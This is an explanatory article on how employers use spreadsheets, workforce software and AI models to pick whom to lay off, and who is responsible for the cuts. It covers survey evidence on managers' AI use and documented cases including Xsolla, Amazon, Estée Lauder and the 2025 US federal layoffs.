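# AI systems that recommend layoffs, and who is responsible for the cuts

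## How layoffs are decided and where software enters

A layoff, or reduction in force, ends jobs for business reasons, usually several at once, whereas a firing removes one person for conduct or performance. Employers who cut only some of the people doing a job need a way to compare them, and they now often use software, such as a spreadsheet with weighted criteria, a workforce-planning product or, in some companies, an AI model that scores people or proposes names. If the resulting list is unfair, it can be hard to tell who should be held responsible, because the executive who ordered the savings, the manager who supplied the ratings and the company that sold the software each did only part of the work.

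Published guides to running an American layoff list the steps in roughly the same order. Many come from firms that sell layoff services or software, so they are better evidence of what advisers recommend than of what employers do.

### From the savings target to the notice

A small team usually runs the layoff process. MRA's *Preparing for a Reduction in Force or Position Eliminations* (2023), a guide from an employers' association, puts senior managers, personnel staff and an employment lawyer on the team.

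According to *Making Workforce Reduction Decisions*, a guide from the workforce analytics vendor Visier, most reductions begin with a figure from the finance department, and the personnel department receives "a target, not a rationale". At this stage, employers mostly use software to calculate costs and headcount. Visier's product forecasts how many people will retire or resign anyway, and the company reports that one healthcare organisation avoided $1.5 million in layoff costs by counting expected retirements towards its target. Employers need not consider individual employees yet, although the same product also estimates who is likely to quit.

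The employer next decides which jobs to cut. Nearly all advisers say to choose positions before people, and SHRM's *How to Reduce Risk in Workforce Reductions*, from the main American association of personnel managers, recommends working from an organisation chart that shows positions without names. This is partly for legal reasons, because an employer who picks the people first and then builds criteria around them will struggle to explain the result. Workday's *Organizational Design and Scenario Modeling Software* describes a tool for this step. Planners drag boxes around a chart, see the cost of each version, send the preferred one for approval and transfer it to the personnel system. This kind of tool doesn't score employees, but when only one person holds a job, choosing that job also selects the person.

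When several people hold the same job, the team has to decide which employees to compare. SHRM gives the example of an employer that needs only seven of its eleven managers. In American law, the group being compared is called the "decisional unit". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, gives examples in its guidance *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*. If an employer must cut 10 percent of a facility's workforce, the unit is the whole facility. If an employer must cut 15 jobs and considers only the accounting department, the unit is that department.

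Personnel software can list everyone in a job category within seconds, at one site or at all of them, but comparing sites can have legal consequences. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), if an employer compares seniority rosters or similar factors across several facilities before choosing one, all of those facilities become the decisional unit. A personnel department's check for compliance with discrimination law does not enlarge the unit. Under that wording, an employer that ranked employees at every office to see which offices had weak scores could widen its unit unintentionally.

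Then the team settles the selection criteria, the measures by which it will pick people from the pool. Ahn (2026), in *How do companies decide who to lay off?*, an article for a firm that sells layoff services, distinguishes five methods:

- length of service, with the last hired leaving first;
- employment status, with contingent and part-time workers leaving first;
- documented performance;
- skills the business will need next;
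- a weighted score that combines several factors.

Length of service is the easiest criterion to defend in court, but it ignores how well people work. Selecting by performance serves the business better, but ratings are partly subjective. Ahn calls ratings that managers changed after the layoff decision the clearest warning sign an opposing lawyer can find. SHRM suggests combining the two criteria by laying off the weakest performers first, then going by seniority, while exempting the strongest performers.

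What software contributes to the criteria is chiefly the records: hours, sales, cases closed, past ratings. It can also contribute predictions, and here Ahn's advice is awkward for vendors. She warns that a worker's potential for promotion and risk of being poached by a competitor do not stand up as criteria, because both are forecasts about a person and not facts about their work. Visier's estimate of who is likely to resign is a forecast of just that kind. (The company recommends it for finding strong performers to hold on to, which is a different use, though nothing about the number itself prevents an employer from turning it round.)

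Once the criteria are set, managers or software can rank the workers. Ahn thinks the process most often goes wrong when managers do the ranking, because those who aren't told the reasons for the layoff rank on impression. Software combines the factors into a total score for each worker and sorts the scores. Lutes's *Employee Layoff Selection Tool* offers employers a ready-made program that rates employees against criteria the user chooses and ranks them.

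A ranked list of scores can look more conclusive than it is. *A layoff selection score needs an explanation someone can review* (2026), George Azadian's article in the trade publication Human Resources Director, gives the hypothetical example of a Californian customer support team scored on attendance, tickets resolved and managers' ratings. One employee ranks near the bottom, but the spreadsheet does not show that she was on leave for part of the period, that she took unusually complex tickets, or that two managers rated on different scales. Azadian also raises the problem of missing values. If the program reads a blank cell as zero, whoever accepted that default setting has made a substantive decision about the worker, perhaps without noticing.

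The draft list then goes to lawyers and personnel staff, who check it for discrimination, including disparate impact. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral falls more heavily on a protected group and is not necessary for the job, even if nobody intended to discriminate. In an EEOC example that Ahn repeats, women make up 30 percent of a workforce but 85 percent of the people on the layoff list, because the employer had recently hired more women and was letting the newest staff go. EEOC staff lawyers (2000) explained in an informal letter that once a worker proves such an effect, usually with statistics, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the worker can still win by proving that another practice would have served the employer's purposes with less harm to the group.

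Protected leave is medical, parental or family leave that an employer may not by law hold against a worker. Someone who has taken such leave can still lose their job in a genuine reduction in staff, but the employer may not penalise the leave through an attendance score, as Azadian notes.

Software can run this check too. *Separation Compliance*, a product page from the vendor Onwards HR, advertises automatic disparate impact analysis among other layoff functions. The arithmetic is simple, but deciding how to respond to a bad result is harder. Ahn advises revising the criteria and running the ranking again. Swapping individual names to balance the list would itself be deliberate discrimination.

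It is uncertain how much legal weight the disparate impact check will keep in the United States. The Justice Department has concluded that the EEOC's long-standing approach to disparate impact is unconstitutional, according to the law firm Constangy's *DOJ says EEOC’s disparate impact standards are unconstitutional*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the EEOC's decades-old guidelines has gone to the White House for review. The statute has not changed, and workers and state agencies can still sue under it.

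The last step is to notify workers. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Plant Closings and Layoffs*, the federal WARN Act requires employers with 100 or more employees to give at least 60 days' written notice of a plant closing or mass layoff that affects 50 or more people at one site, with exceptions for events such as natural disasters. Onwards HR's software generates these notices. An employer that also wants departing workers aged 40 or over to waive age discrimination claims, typically in return for severance pay, must give them 45 days to consider the agreement. It must also disclose in writing the decisional unit, the eligibility factors, and the job titles and ages of those it selected and those it kept. Workers can use this information to see whether the cuts fell more heavily on older colleagues, but it doesn't include individual scores, so a worker can't learn from it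 why she was selected.

### Four degrees of involvement

"The company used AI in its layoffs" could describe almost any of these steps. The software's role falls into roughly four levels, depending on how close it came to naming a person, and Azadian's support team can illustrate them.

At the lowest level of involvement, software supplies data. For example, a ticketing system counts how many tickets each employee closed, and a manager uses the counts to rank the team. At the next level, the software combines tickets, attendance and ratings into one score for each employee, and the manager decides what to do with the scores. At the third level, it recommends a list of people to lay off, which someone can accept or change. At the highest level, the software decides, and the dismissals take effect without anyone's approval.

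These degrees are not sharply separated. If the target already requires twelve cuts from a team of sixty, the twelve lowest scores amount to a list of names, whether or not the vendor calls its product a recommendation. A manager who approves a recommended list without reading it has effectively left the decision to the software. Establishing which degree an employer reached therefore requires knowing what people did with the output as well as how the product is described, and people's use of the output is often disputed. Workers suing Meta allege that AI tools scored their productivity during protected leave and that the scores determined who lost their jobs. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) reports that a judge declined in July 2026 to block the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the claims. *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees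 on protected leave* (Tilo, 2026) reports Meta's position that such decisions are "made by people".

How involved software is in a layoff decision also has little to do with how advanced it is. A weighted spreadsheet scores people just as a machine-learning model does, though Azadian cautions against calling an ordinary spreadsheet AI. California law uses a broader term, automated decision system, and defines it by function. The term covers software that makes decisions about people, or helps humans make them, by scoring, classifying or recommending.

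### AI that picks the people and AI that replaces the work

News reports about "AI layoffs" usually concern work that a machine has taken over, rather than software that recommends layoffs. The two are easy to confuse, but either can happen without the other.

Suppose an insurer with sixty claims handlers buys an AI model that settles simple claims. A fifth of the work disappears, and twelve people have to go. The union contract says that the last hired leave first, so a clerk sorts the staff by hiring date and lists the twelve most recent hires. AI caused this layoff but had no part in choosing who left. Now suppose the insurer automates nothing but loses its largest client, and twelve people again have to go. This time the personnel department uses an AI model to score all sixty handlers, and the insurer dismisses the twelve with the lowest scores, so AI selected the people even though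 it replaced none of their work.

Visier's guide distinguishes between layoffs that happen because AI has taken over roles and layoffs that an employer makes to free money for AI investment. In the second kind, AI is a reason for the cut, although it may not yet do any of the departing employees' work.

This distinction matters when reading official records. Ahn reports that several American states have begun to require employers to disclose whether AI or other technology drove a layoff, including New York, which added a question about AI to its layoff filing in 2025. Because the question is about cause, the insurer that lost its client could truthfully answer no, and the filing would not show that a model had picked all twelve people.

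### Who might answer for a cut

In the second version of the insurer's layoff, at least five parties contributed to the outcome. An executive set the target. Line managers wrote the performance ratings that went into the model. The personnel department chose the weights, ran the ranking and checked the list. A software vendor sold the scoring product. A model developer, possibly a different company, built the AI model that the vendor's product runs on.

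The question of who is "responsible" for a layoff can be about moral responsibility, liability or accountability. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise for an outcome, and it normally depends on what someone knew and could have done. Liability means being legally required to pay for a harm or put it right. Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences, such as a board, a regulator or a court.

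Suppose the scoring product treats three months of parental leave as three months of low output, and a handler who would otherwise have been safe drops into the bottom twelve. The insurer is the obvious party to be liable, because the duty not to count the leave against her falls on the employer and, as Azadian puts it, using a tool does not shift responsibility for a discriminatory decision onto the software. But the insurer's directors may have known nothing about the flaw. Blame could belong mainly to a line manager who saw the handler's name, knew about the leave and kept quiet, or to an engineer at the vendor who knew how the product treated absences and let it ship. Neither would necessarily owe the handler money. The head of personnel may have to explain the list to the chief executive and later to a judge, even if she took every reasonable precaution.

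The executive made the most consequential choice, to lay off twelve people, but she may bear no blame for the error that put this particular claims handler among them. The model developer may never learn that anyone used its model to rank claims handlers.

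## What employers and managers say in surveys

Employers seldom disclose whether software helped them choose whom to lay off. Marketplace's *Algorithms may start deciding who gets fired*, an interview with an early survey's author, reported that there was plenty of speculation about algorithms in recent layoffs but that no employer had disclosed using one. Estimates of how common the practice is therefore come from surveys. Their headline figures range from 14 to 98 percent, mostly because the pollsters asked different people about different things.

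### The 98 percent figure

The highest number comes from Capterra, a business software review website, which surveyed 300 personnel leaders at American companies, all directors or above, in November 2022. Westfall reports in *Algorithms Will Make Critical Talent Decisions in the Next Recession* that 98 percent expected their department to rely "at least somewhat" on software and algorithms for recommendations on reducing labour costs if a recession came in 2023.

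That wording covers far more than layoffs by AI. An employer can reduce labour costs by trimming training, recruitment or benefits without dismissing anyone. "Software and algorithms" is also broad, and Westfall describes three kinds. Descriptive tools show past records, such as training costs that have risen three years running, and leave the conclusion to a person. Predictive tools estimate what will happen next. Prescriptive tools recommend a course of action, so a department can enter performance data and the number of people to lay off, and the program recommends whom to dismiss. The 98 percent would include a director who planned to look at salaries in a spreadsheet or on a dashboard as well as one who planned to ask a program for names.

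Most of the data these leaders said they would use for layoffs were of a kind employers kept long before they had AI. HCM Technology Report's *Hidden Traps Lurk When Using Algorithms to Make Layoff Decisions* lists skills (71 percent), performance (70 percent), full-time or part-time status (68 percent) and attendance (65 percent).

In the same survey, 47 percent of the leaders who expected to rely on software were completely comfortable making layoff decisions based on its recommendations, and 50 percent were completely confident that those recommendations would be unbiased. Asked about data and gut instinct, 35 percent said they would go mostly or solely by data, 20 percent mostly or solely by instinct, and 46 percent, according to Marketplace, by both equally. These questions were about a hypothetical recession, and none came in 2023, so nobody can check the answers against what the same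 departments did.

The Becker's Hospital Review headline *98% of HR managers use AI to make layoff decisions* misreported the figure. It presented an expectation as current practice, and replaced software with AI and labour costs with layoffs. Verma's Washington Post article, *AI is starting to pick who gets laid off*, was more careful with the 98 percent but misreported another result. Verma wrote that 70 percent of respondents considered performance the most important factor, but Capterra had asked only which data they would use, and slightly more respondents picked skills than performance.

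### Managers who use AI on their own staff

Later surveys included questions specifically about AI. For Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, the online polling platform Pollfish surveyed 1,342 American managers, starting on 24 June 2025. About 65 percent used AI at work, and 94 percent of those used it in decisions about their direct reports. Of that last group, 64 percent used it to determine terminations and 66 percent used it to determine layoffs. The layoff figure is equivalent to about 40 percent of all managers surveyed (0.65 × 0.94 × 0.66).

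Even 40 percent would be a lot, but it's unclear how these managers used AI. The main tool was ChatGPT for 53 percent of the AI users, Microsoft's Copilot for 29 percent and Google's Gemini for 16 percent. These are general-purpose assistants, and a manager usually has to tell them about the employees. A manager could plausibly count either asking a chatbot about notice periods or pasting in the whole team's ratings and asking for three people to lay off as using AI for layoffs.

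About a fifth of the managers who used AI to manage staff said they let it make decisions without human input often (16 percent) or all the time (5 percent). The question covered managing staff in general, and nearly all of the same managers used AI for things like training materials and development plans, so the figure doesn't show how many let AI decide whom to dismiss. Law and the Workplace's *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025), written by employment lawyers, introduces the findings with "If a recent survey is to be believed", but still warns that managers may be using AI in personnel decisions more than their employers realise.

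Another reason for care with Resume Builder's headlines is that one overstates how many managers have replaced their direct reports with AI. It puts the share at a quarter. Among managers who use AI to manage people, 46 percent had been asked to assess whether it could replace a position, and 57 percent of those concluded that it could, which makes 26 percent of the whole group. At most 20 percent went ahead. The headline figure seems to include everyone who thought a replacement was possible.

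The survey most directly about layoffs is *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026), which ResumeTemplates.com commissioned, again through Pollfish. In July 2026 it questioned 1,000 American managers who worked at companies with more than 500 employees and already used AI in decisions about their staff. Of these, 59 percent used AI to help decide whom to lay off, and 24 percent did so often or all the time. The figure in the title therefore applies only to managers who already used AI in staff decisions, and the survey does not indicate how many managers do.

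Its most alarming result is that 43 percent of managers had at least occasionally let AI make a layoff decision without human review, and 17 percent did so often or all the time. If that 43 percent is a share of the whole sample, as the 59 percent is, then nearly three-quarters of the managers who used AI for layoffs had at some point let it decide alone. This is hard to reconcile with advisers' accounts of layoffs at large companies, where personnel staff and lawyers check the list after the manager finishes it. Perhaps many of these managers meant that they had passed on the AI's output unchanged, without knowing what happened to it afterwards.

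Managers who trusted the tool more were also more likely to have let it run without review. Among those very confident in its layoff recommendations, 80 percent had done so, compared with 52 percent of the somewhat confident and 3 percent of those with no confidence. Although 91 percent of all respondents said they would override a recommendation they disagreed with, a manager who doesn't examine a recommendation has little chance to disagree with it.

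In the same survey, 80 percent of managers who used AI for layoffs said they had it consider performance and productivity scores, 31 percent frequent sick days or medical leave, and 14 percent age. A heading in the report describes the 31 percent as using AI to "target" workers on sick leave, but their answers show only that the AI considered sick days or medical leave, not how much weight it gave them.

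MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, a third Pollfish survey, covers 1,000 American personnel employees in March 2026. It reports that 51 percent were confident that AI is used fairly in layoffs, 23 percent had doubts and 26 percent did not use AI in layoff decisions. Many of the 74 percent who gave an opinion about fairness had probably not used AI in a layoff themselves, since only 52 percent of all respondents said they used AI for workforce planning, which included restructuring.

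### Surveys that sample firms

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, selected its respondents more carefully. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) used telephone interviews from 2024 with 6,047 mid-level managers at firms with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The survey sampled firms by size and sector and weighted the answers to represent each country's firms.

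The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* covers software that does all or part of a manager's job, even if it only collects data about workers. Interviewers asked managers about 15 uses, from setting work schedules to keeping a performance leaderboard. In the United States, 90 percent of firms had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 percent in the four European countries and 40 percent in Japan. Not all of the tools use AI, and neither layoffs nor dismissals are on the list. The nearest item is a tool to sanction poor performance, which 14 percent of firms across the six countries had. The survey is the best designed of the group, but it doesn't measure how many firms use AI to recommend layoffs. It does show that many employers already hold data they could use to build a layoff score, since more than three-quarters of the American managers said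 their firms provided ten or more of the 15 tools.

In the OECD survey, 28 percent of managers whose firms used these tools said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. This was the most common concern, just ahead of being unable to follow the software's logic and inadequate protection of workers' health, at 27 percent each. Nearly two-thirds had at least one such concern, although 60 percent also thought the tools had improved their decisions. The survey asked about tools for a range of decisions, including shift scheduling, but not about layoffs specifically. Concern might well be more common for layoffs, where a mistake means somebody loses a job.

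The US Census Bureau has the largest survey sample on AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers that about 117,000 businesses gave in the winter of 2025–26. Only 18 percent used AI in any business function. Weighted by number of employees, the figure is 32 percent, because large firms use AI more. Human resources was one of the 15 functions in the questionnaire (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*), but the most common uses were in sales and marketing, strategy, and information technology. The response rate was only around 10 percent, so even this official survey may be skewed if the firms that replied differ from those that didn't.

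Personnel departments that have adopted AI seem to use it mainly for purposes other than recommending layoffs. SHRM surveyed its own research panel in December 2025 and found that 39 percent of personnel departments had adopted AI. Recruiting was the most common use, at 27 percent, while labour and employee relations and talent management were among the least common. SHRM did not weight the answers, and its report gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. In Germany, *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2026) combined interviews with a survey of 410 people and likewise found that AI mainly made work more efficient by automating repetitive tasks.

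A higher figure comes from the employment law firm Littler, which surveyed more than 300 American executives, company lawyers and personnel staff. Littler (2026) reports that 54 percent of their organisations used AI in human resources. But these organisations were more likely to use AI than most. Only 6 percent used none for any purpose, according to HR Dive (2026), compared with more than four-fifths of American firms in the Census figures. Littler also found that 15 percent had cut staff, or were doing so, because they expected efficiency gains from AI, but this figure doesn't show whether AI helped choose whom to lay off.

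### How common the practice is

Sample size matters less here than how the pollsters found their respondents. Chance can shift a result by about six percentage points either way in a random sample of 300, and by less than three in one of 1,342. Those margins don't include the error from relying on people who sign up to an online panel and describe themselves as managers. The sponsors also had an interest in striking results. Capterra's report ends by directing readers to its list of recommended analytics products, and the resume websites sell to worried job seekers. The OECD and the Census Bureau have nothing comparable to sell, but they asked about the subject less directly.

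The Census figures make Resume Builder's implied 40 percent look too high. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms in which workers use AI for any task account for 41 percent of employment. For 40 percent of American managers to have used AI on layoffs, almost every manager in those firms must have done so. The comparison is rough because Resume Builder excluded the smallest companies and managers without a degree, and whoever filled in the Census form may not have known how colleagues were using ChatGPT. But those differences would have to be very large to reconcile the two surveys.

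The surveys are reasonable evidence that managers are willing to use AI in layoff decisions. Many American managers told pollsters that they consult it about whom to lay off, and some admitted to not checking the answer. The surveys are poor evidence of what happened in any actual layoff, because "use" could mean that the output decided who was cut or that the manager glanced at it and kept the names he already had in mind. No survey here counted how often managers rejected a recommendation, as opposed to how many said they would. Nor did any count the people who lost their jobs, so a manager who once asked a chatbot about a single position counts as much as one who used it to cut two hundred.

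Most American companies with personnel departments probably use software of some kind to plan layoffs, if only for the records. A minority of managers, probably well under two in five, have asked an AI model about layoffs, often using a general chatbot and sometimes without their employer's knowledge. Personnel departments probably use AI formally to recommend whom to lay off less often than that, since in late 2025 most of SHRM's survey respondents had no AI in their departments for any purpose. Nobody has measured the share of layoffs in which an AI model proposed the list.

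## Documented cases in companies and government

A leaked email, a lawyer's letter or a lawsuit has revealed some details of a handful of layoffs and mass dismissals. These cases are probably not typical, since they became public when workers complained or an executive was unusually frank. Much of what outsiders know about the software also comes from the employers, who had reasons to exaggerate or understate its role.

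### Xsolla and Amazon

The clearest example of a layoff by algorithm comes from Xsolla, a company that processes payments for video games. In August 2021 its founder and chief executive, Aleksandr Agapitov, dismissed about 150 employees by email, mainly at its office in Perm, Russia. Game World Observer's *Xsolla fires 150 employees using big data and AI analysis* (2021) includes a translation of the email, in which Agapitov wrote that his big data team had analysed the recipients' activity in Gmail, chats, documents, dashboards and the work-management programs Jira and Confluence, and had "tagged you as unengaged and unproductive employees". He took this to mean that they had not always been working when they were supposed to be working from home.

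Xsolla confirmed to reporters that the email was genuine, according to WN Hub's *Xsolla laid off about 150 employees*, so there is little doubt about what Agapitov told his staff. The details of the system are much less clear. The Bell's *Top tech company uses AI to fire 30% of workforce* reports him as saying that an AI system, which employees hadn't known about, determined which 147 of roughly 500 staff would be laid off. In the email, he credited a team of people. Both accounts could be true, since somebody has to decide how much activity is enough, but neither gives the cut-off or mentions any allowance for work that leaves few traces in those programs, such as a day spent on the phone.

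Although the email reads like a dismissal for poor performance, this was a layoff. Agapitov said at an online press conference that the company was no longer growing by 40 percent, according to WN Hub's *Xsolla attributed the layoffs to a slowdown in growth*. He gave slower growth as the reason for the cuts, and the activity data determined who was chosen. PocketGamer.biz's *Xsolla lays off 150 staff members, CEO tweet sparks further outrage* mentions a later Forbes Russia interview which suggested that 60 of the email's recipients might stay. If they did, Xsolla reversed about two-fifths of its system's choices soon after announcing them. One laid-off programmer sued for reinstatement, back pay and a million roubles in damages, according to WN Hub.

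The firings at Amazon's warehouse in Baltimore raise similar questions about automation, but the workers lost their jobs for missing targets, not because Amazon needed fewer people. Lecher (2019) first reported the case in *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'*, for the technology news site The Verge. He had obtained a letter that a lawyer for Amazon sent in September 2018 to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that hears complaints of unfair labour practices.

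Between August 2017 and September 2018, Amazon fired about 300 full-time workers at its Baltimore fulfillment center, roughly a tenth of the site's workforce, for inefficiency. A system tracked how efficiently employees assembled orders for shipment, according to Technical.ly's *Amazon fired 300 Baltimore fulfillment center employees in a year over productivity*. CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* quotes a lawyer's statement that the system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations regarding quality or productivity without input from supervisors".

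Amazon then denied to the press that it dismisses anyone "through an automatic system". This denial can be partly reconciled with the lawyer's account. According to that account, as described in KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, managers could stop a warning if they were satisfied with the worker's explanation, and the system ended someone's employment only after several warnings. A manager could therefore have stepped in before each dismissal. Whether this amounted to human review depends on how often managers stopped warnings, a number Amazon's statements don't include. Stopping a third of them would show that managers were exercising judgment, while stopping one in a thousand would mean the dismissals were in effect automatic.

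The statements may differ in emphasis because they had different audiences. Workers often go to the labour board because they believe an employer has retaliated against them for organising or for complaining together. If this complaint alleged retaliation, Amazon's lawyer had a good reason to stress automation, because a supervisor with no say in a dismissal could not have used it to retaliate. When reporters asked about robots firing people, the company had an incentive to play down automation. The letter is still strong evidence, because a lawyer takes a serious risk by misdescribing a client's system to a federal agency, but the lawyer wrote it to win an argument about supervisors rather than to explain how the software worked.

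### Estée Lauder, Accenture and Google

The best-known British case involves three make-up artists at MAC, an Estée Lauder brand. The company told them that it was making redundancies (layoffs) and that they would have to reapply for their jobs. The process included a video interview on software from HireVue, an American recruiting company. Personnel Today's *Estée Lauder staff win payout after being ‘sacked by algorithm’* (2022) reports that the software assessed the content of their answers and their expressions, and compared the results with other data about their job performance.

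All three lost their jobs, although none had ever received a warning about her work. One of them, identified only as Onieka in the BBC documentary *Computer Says No*, described her record as "gleaming". Cosmetics Business reports that the interview included a question about how to create a smokey eye, but the women were not asked to show any make-up they had done. They took legal action, and in March 2022 The Times reported that Estée Lauder had settled (*Payout for Estée Lauder women ‘sacked by algorithm’*).

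Estée Lauder replied that the video assessment accounted for only 1 percent of its decision-making and that a human did the rest, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Computer says no* (2022). The firm's employment lawyers ask whether the company had outsourced its decision to a machine and answer, "Well yes, but mainly no." GCI Magazine's *Estée Lauder Settles with Makeup Artists Fired via Algorithm* reports that the company also denied failing to tell the women about the assessment.

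If the 1 percent was a weight in a total score, the video was worth one point out of 100 and could have changed the outcome only for a woman who finished within a point of somebody who kept her job. But it could have had more influence if the person scoring the other 99 points saw the video result first. The case settled, so no tribunal examined the question. The women's account and the company's figure are both plausible, and there isn't enough public evidence to decide between them.

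The evidence is weaker still for the August 2022 cuts to about 60 Accenture employees who worked on Facebook. Accenture is a consulting firm that supplied content moderators and other staff to Facebook's parent company, Meta. Computing's headline, *Meta lets algorithm pick 60 employees to fire*, names the wrong employer. Business Insider's original report relied on the workers' own accounts of a video call. In Engadget's retelling, *Dozens of Facebook contractors lost their jobs*, Accenture's representatives gave no reason for the cuts and told the workers that an algorithm had selected them "at random".

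Computing reports that the workers were notified on 16 August, were to stop work by 2 September, and would receive their last pay on 3 October. ForkLog reports that they could apply for other jobs at Accenture, that Facebook declined to comment, and that an Accenture spokesperson denied firing anybody. Accenture had responded similarly to earlier reports of cuts at its Austin office, when International Business Times quoted a spokesperson as calling it "inaccurate" to report a layoff there. Accenture may have regarded the workers as between assignments, but those who didn't find another position in those weeks were in effect laid off.

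"At random" also makes this an odd example of AI choosing whom to lay off, which is how some coverage presented it. A program that really picks at random measures nothing about anyone, and the meaningful decision is the manager's choice to hold a lottery. That choice might even be defensible among people with similar records, since a draw can't favour a manager's friends. It's also possible that the representatives didn't know how the list was made and said "an algorithm" because it was the vaguest answer available.

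Only suspicion connects software with the layoffs at Google. Its parent company, Alphabet, laid off 12,000 people in January 2023, about 6 percent of the workforce. Former employees compared notes in an online chatroom and could find no pattern in who had been laid off. In a post that Verma could not independently verify, one wondered whether a "mindless algorithm" had made the choices. Google said there had been "no algorithm involved".

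Google's denial is hard to evaluate because "algorithm" can mean many things. Taken literally, the denial would rule out sorting a spreadsheet by performance rating, which would be surprising in a layoff of that size. Google more likely meant that no program had produced the list of names. Verma also quotes Joseph Fuller, a Harvard business professor, who says companies already use software to keep inventories of employees' skills and match people with projects, and can use the same tools for layoffs. If managers consulted such an inventory when choosing whom to lay off, an executive could still truthfully deny using layoff software. But a layoff that looks random from the outside isn't evidence of an algorithm, because cutting whole teams, or letting a hundred managers each apply their own standards, would look just as random to the people affected.

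Courts have looked more closely at Meta's 2026 layoffs and at how Uber and Ola treated their drivers. Among employers' layoffs before 2025, only Xsolla's is both confirmed and described by one of the company's own executives as using data analysis to choose who was cut.

### AutoRIF

In 2025 the United States government cut its workforce on a much larger scale, and many employees feared that an AI model would choose whom to dismiss. Their fear centred on AutoRIF, a program belonging to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency.

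AutoRIF helps agencies rank employees, but federal rules largely determine the ranking. A private employer can largely choose its own selection criteria, whereas a federal agency must use four: the type of appointment, military veterans' preference, length of service and performance ratings. The resulting list, called a "retention register", ranks people in similar jobs within one part of an agency, and those nearest the bottom are laid off first. Performance ratings count as extra years of service. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2025), seven former employees of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explain that three recent ratings of "outstanding" add 20 years. Someone with ten years of government service and three such ratings therefore gets the same service credit as someone with thirty years and no bonus.

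*Reductions in Force*, a page describing the services OPM sells to other agencies, lists "an automated tool for generating RIF retention registers". OPM will also draw up a register by hand, at a different price. The software therefore does work a clerk could do, adding up service credits and sorting employees by published rules. This doesn't require a model that learns from data, so AutoRIF in its traditional form isn't AI in any useful sense. The employing agency also makes the final decision on matters such as whether a displaced employee is qualified to take over someone else's job.

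OPM was already offering agencies help with AutoRIF in 2009, and Kunkler (2025), in *Seems a Bit DOGE-y*, calls the program decades old. Wired had reported that engineers from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led in practice if not in title, were modifying it. In response, Kunkler, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, cautioned that it was unclear how they had changed the program or whether the planned layoffs would involve AI.

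Media Selangor's *DOGE-led software revamp to speed US job cuts* (2025), a reprint of a May 2025 Reuters report, said that OPM was about to roll out the new version. Another reprint, DZRH's *DOGE-led software revamp to speed US job cuts*, cites anonymous sources who told Reuters that the new version would work much faster than the existing manual process. It also had a gentler name, the Workforce Reshaping Tool. DOGE, OPM and the White House did not respond to requests for comment. OPM's page now lists a tool of that name, and its description still mentions only registers.

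The sources described a faster program, and nothing they told Reuters implies that it ranks people by different criteria, but speed alone can matter. Until then, personnel staff had carried out most federal layoffs using spreadsheets of seniority, veteran status and performance, according to The Independent. That work is slow, which gives staff time to notice when a rating looks wrong. A program that produces registers quickly removes this accidental check unless the agency deliberately adds another.

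The roll-out came too late for the largest dismissals of early 2025, which relied on much simpler lists. Soon after President Trump took office, agencies dismissed about 25,000 probationary employees, typically in their first year or two in a job. These were trial-period dismissals, not layoffs under the retention rules. In *Am. Fed. Gov Empl v OPM* (2025), a federal court described how OPM made agencies send it lists of their probationers, sometimes every day, showing whom they had dismissed and whom they planned to keep. An agency that wanted to keep someone had to explain why.

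The court treated this exemptions process as evidence that OPM, not the agencies that employed these people, had the final say over who stayed, because the agencies had to ask OPM for permission to keep them. The same test would be useful for software that recommends layoffs. If a manager can lay off a recommended person without comment but must justify keeping them, the recommendation is already close to a decision. The government has appealed, and according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'* it argues that OPM acted within its authority.

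### The health department's records

On 1 April 2025 HHS sent layoff notices to about 10,000 employees, some as early as two in the morning. Many recipients quickly found mistakes in their notices. Catherine Jackson, who worked on childcare programmes in Seattle, saw a recent performance rating of 3 out of 5, although she had never received less than a 4. Some notices left the field for identifying comparable jobs blank. Others directed employees with concerns to a colleague who had died the year before.

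Jackson and six others sued, and their complaint contains the most detailed account of how the errors arose. According to the complaint, HHS had no single set of personnel records. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, had more than 30 systems covering the same staff. The FDA, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Jackson's office each kept performance ratings in a different program. None of these programs could send the ratings to the department's main personnel system, so staff had to fetch them by hand. Consultants had warned the FDA in 2020 that its systems could produce conflicting data.

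During February and March, OPM, the White House budget office and DOGE asked HHS for information about its staff. The plaintiffs believe that officials then matched records from several systems and used the result to decide where to cut. OPM and the budget office required agencies to confirm that they had reviewed each employee's ratings and length of service, but the plans containing this confirmation were not due until 14 April, two weeks after HHS sent the layoff notices. HHS had delayed the notices by one weekend to "triple check" the data.

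Officials admitted mistakes. A department spokesman, Andrew Nixon, blamed inaccurate data from "multiple, siloed HR divisions" and cited this as a reason for the reorganisation. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the plan had always been to reinstate about a fifth of those cut, "because we'll make mistakes". In a television interview he said that reviewing cuts beforehand "takes too long and you lose political momentum". Government lawyers later argued that he had been talking about cutting the wrong divisions, not about errors in personnel files.

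HHS's main defence is that the errors made no difference because it had eliminated whole offices. It says ratings and similar details appeared in some notices but "were not a factor" in anyone's dismissal. If that's right, Jackson would have lost her job even with a perfect score.

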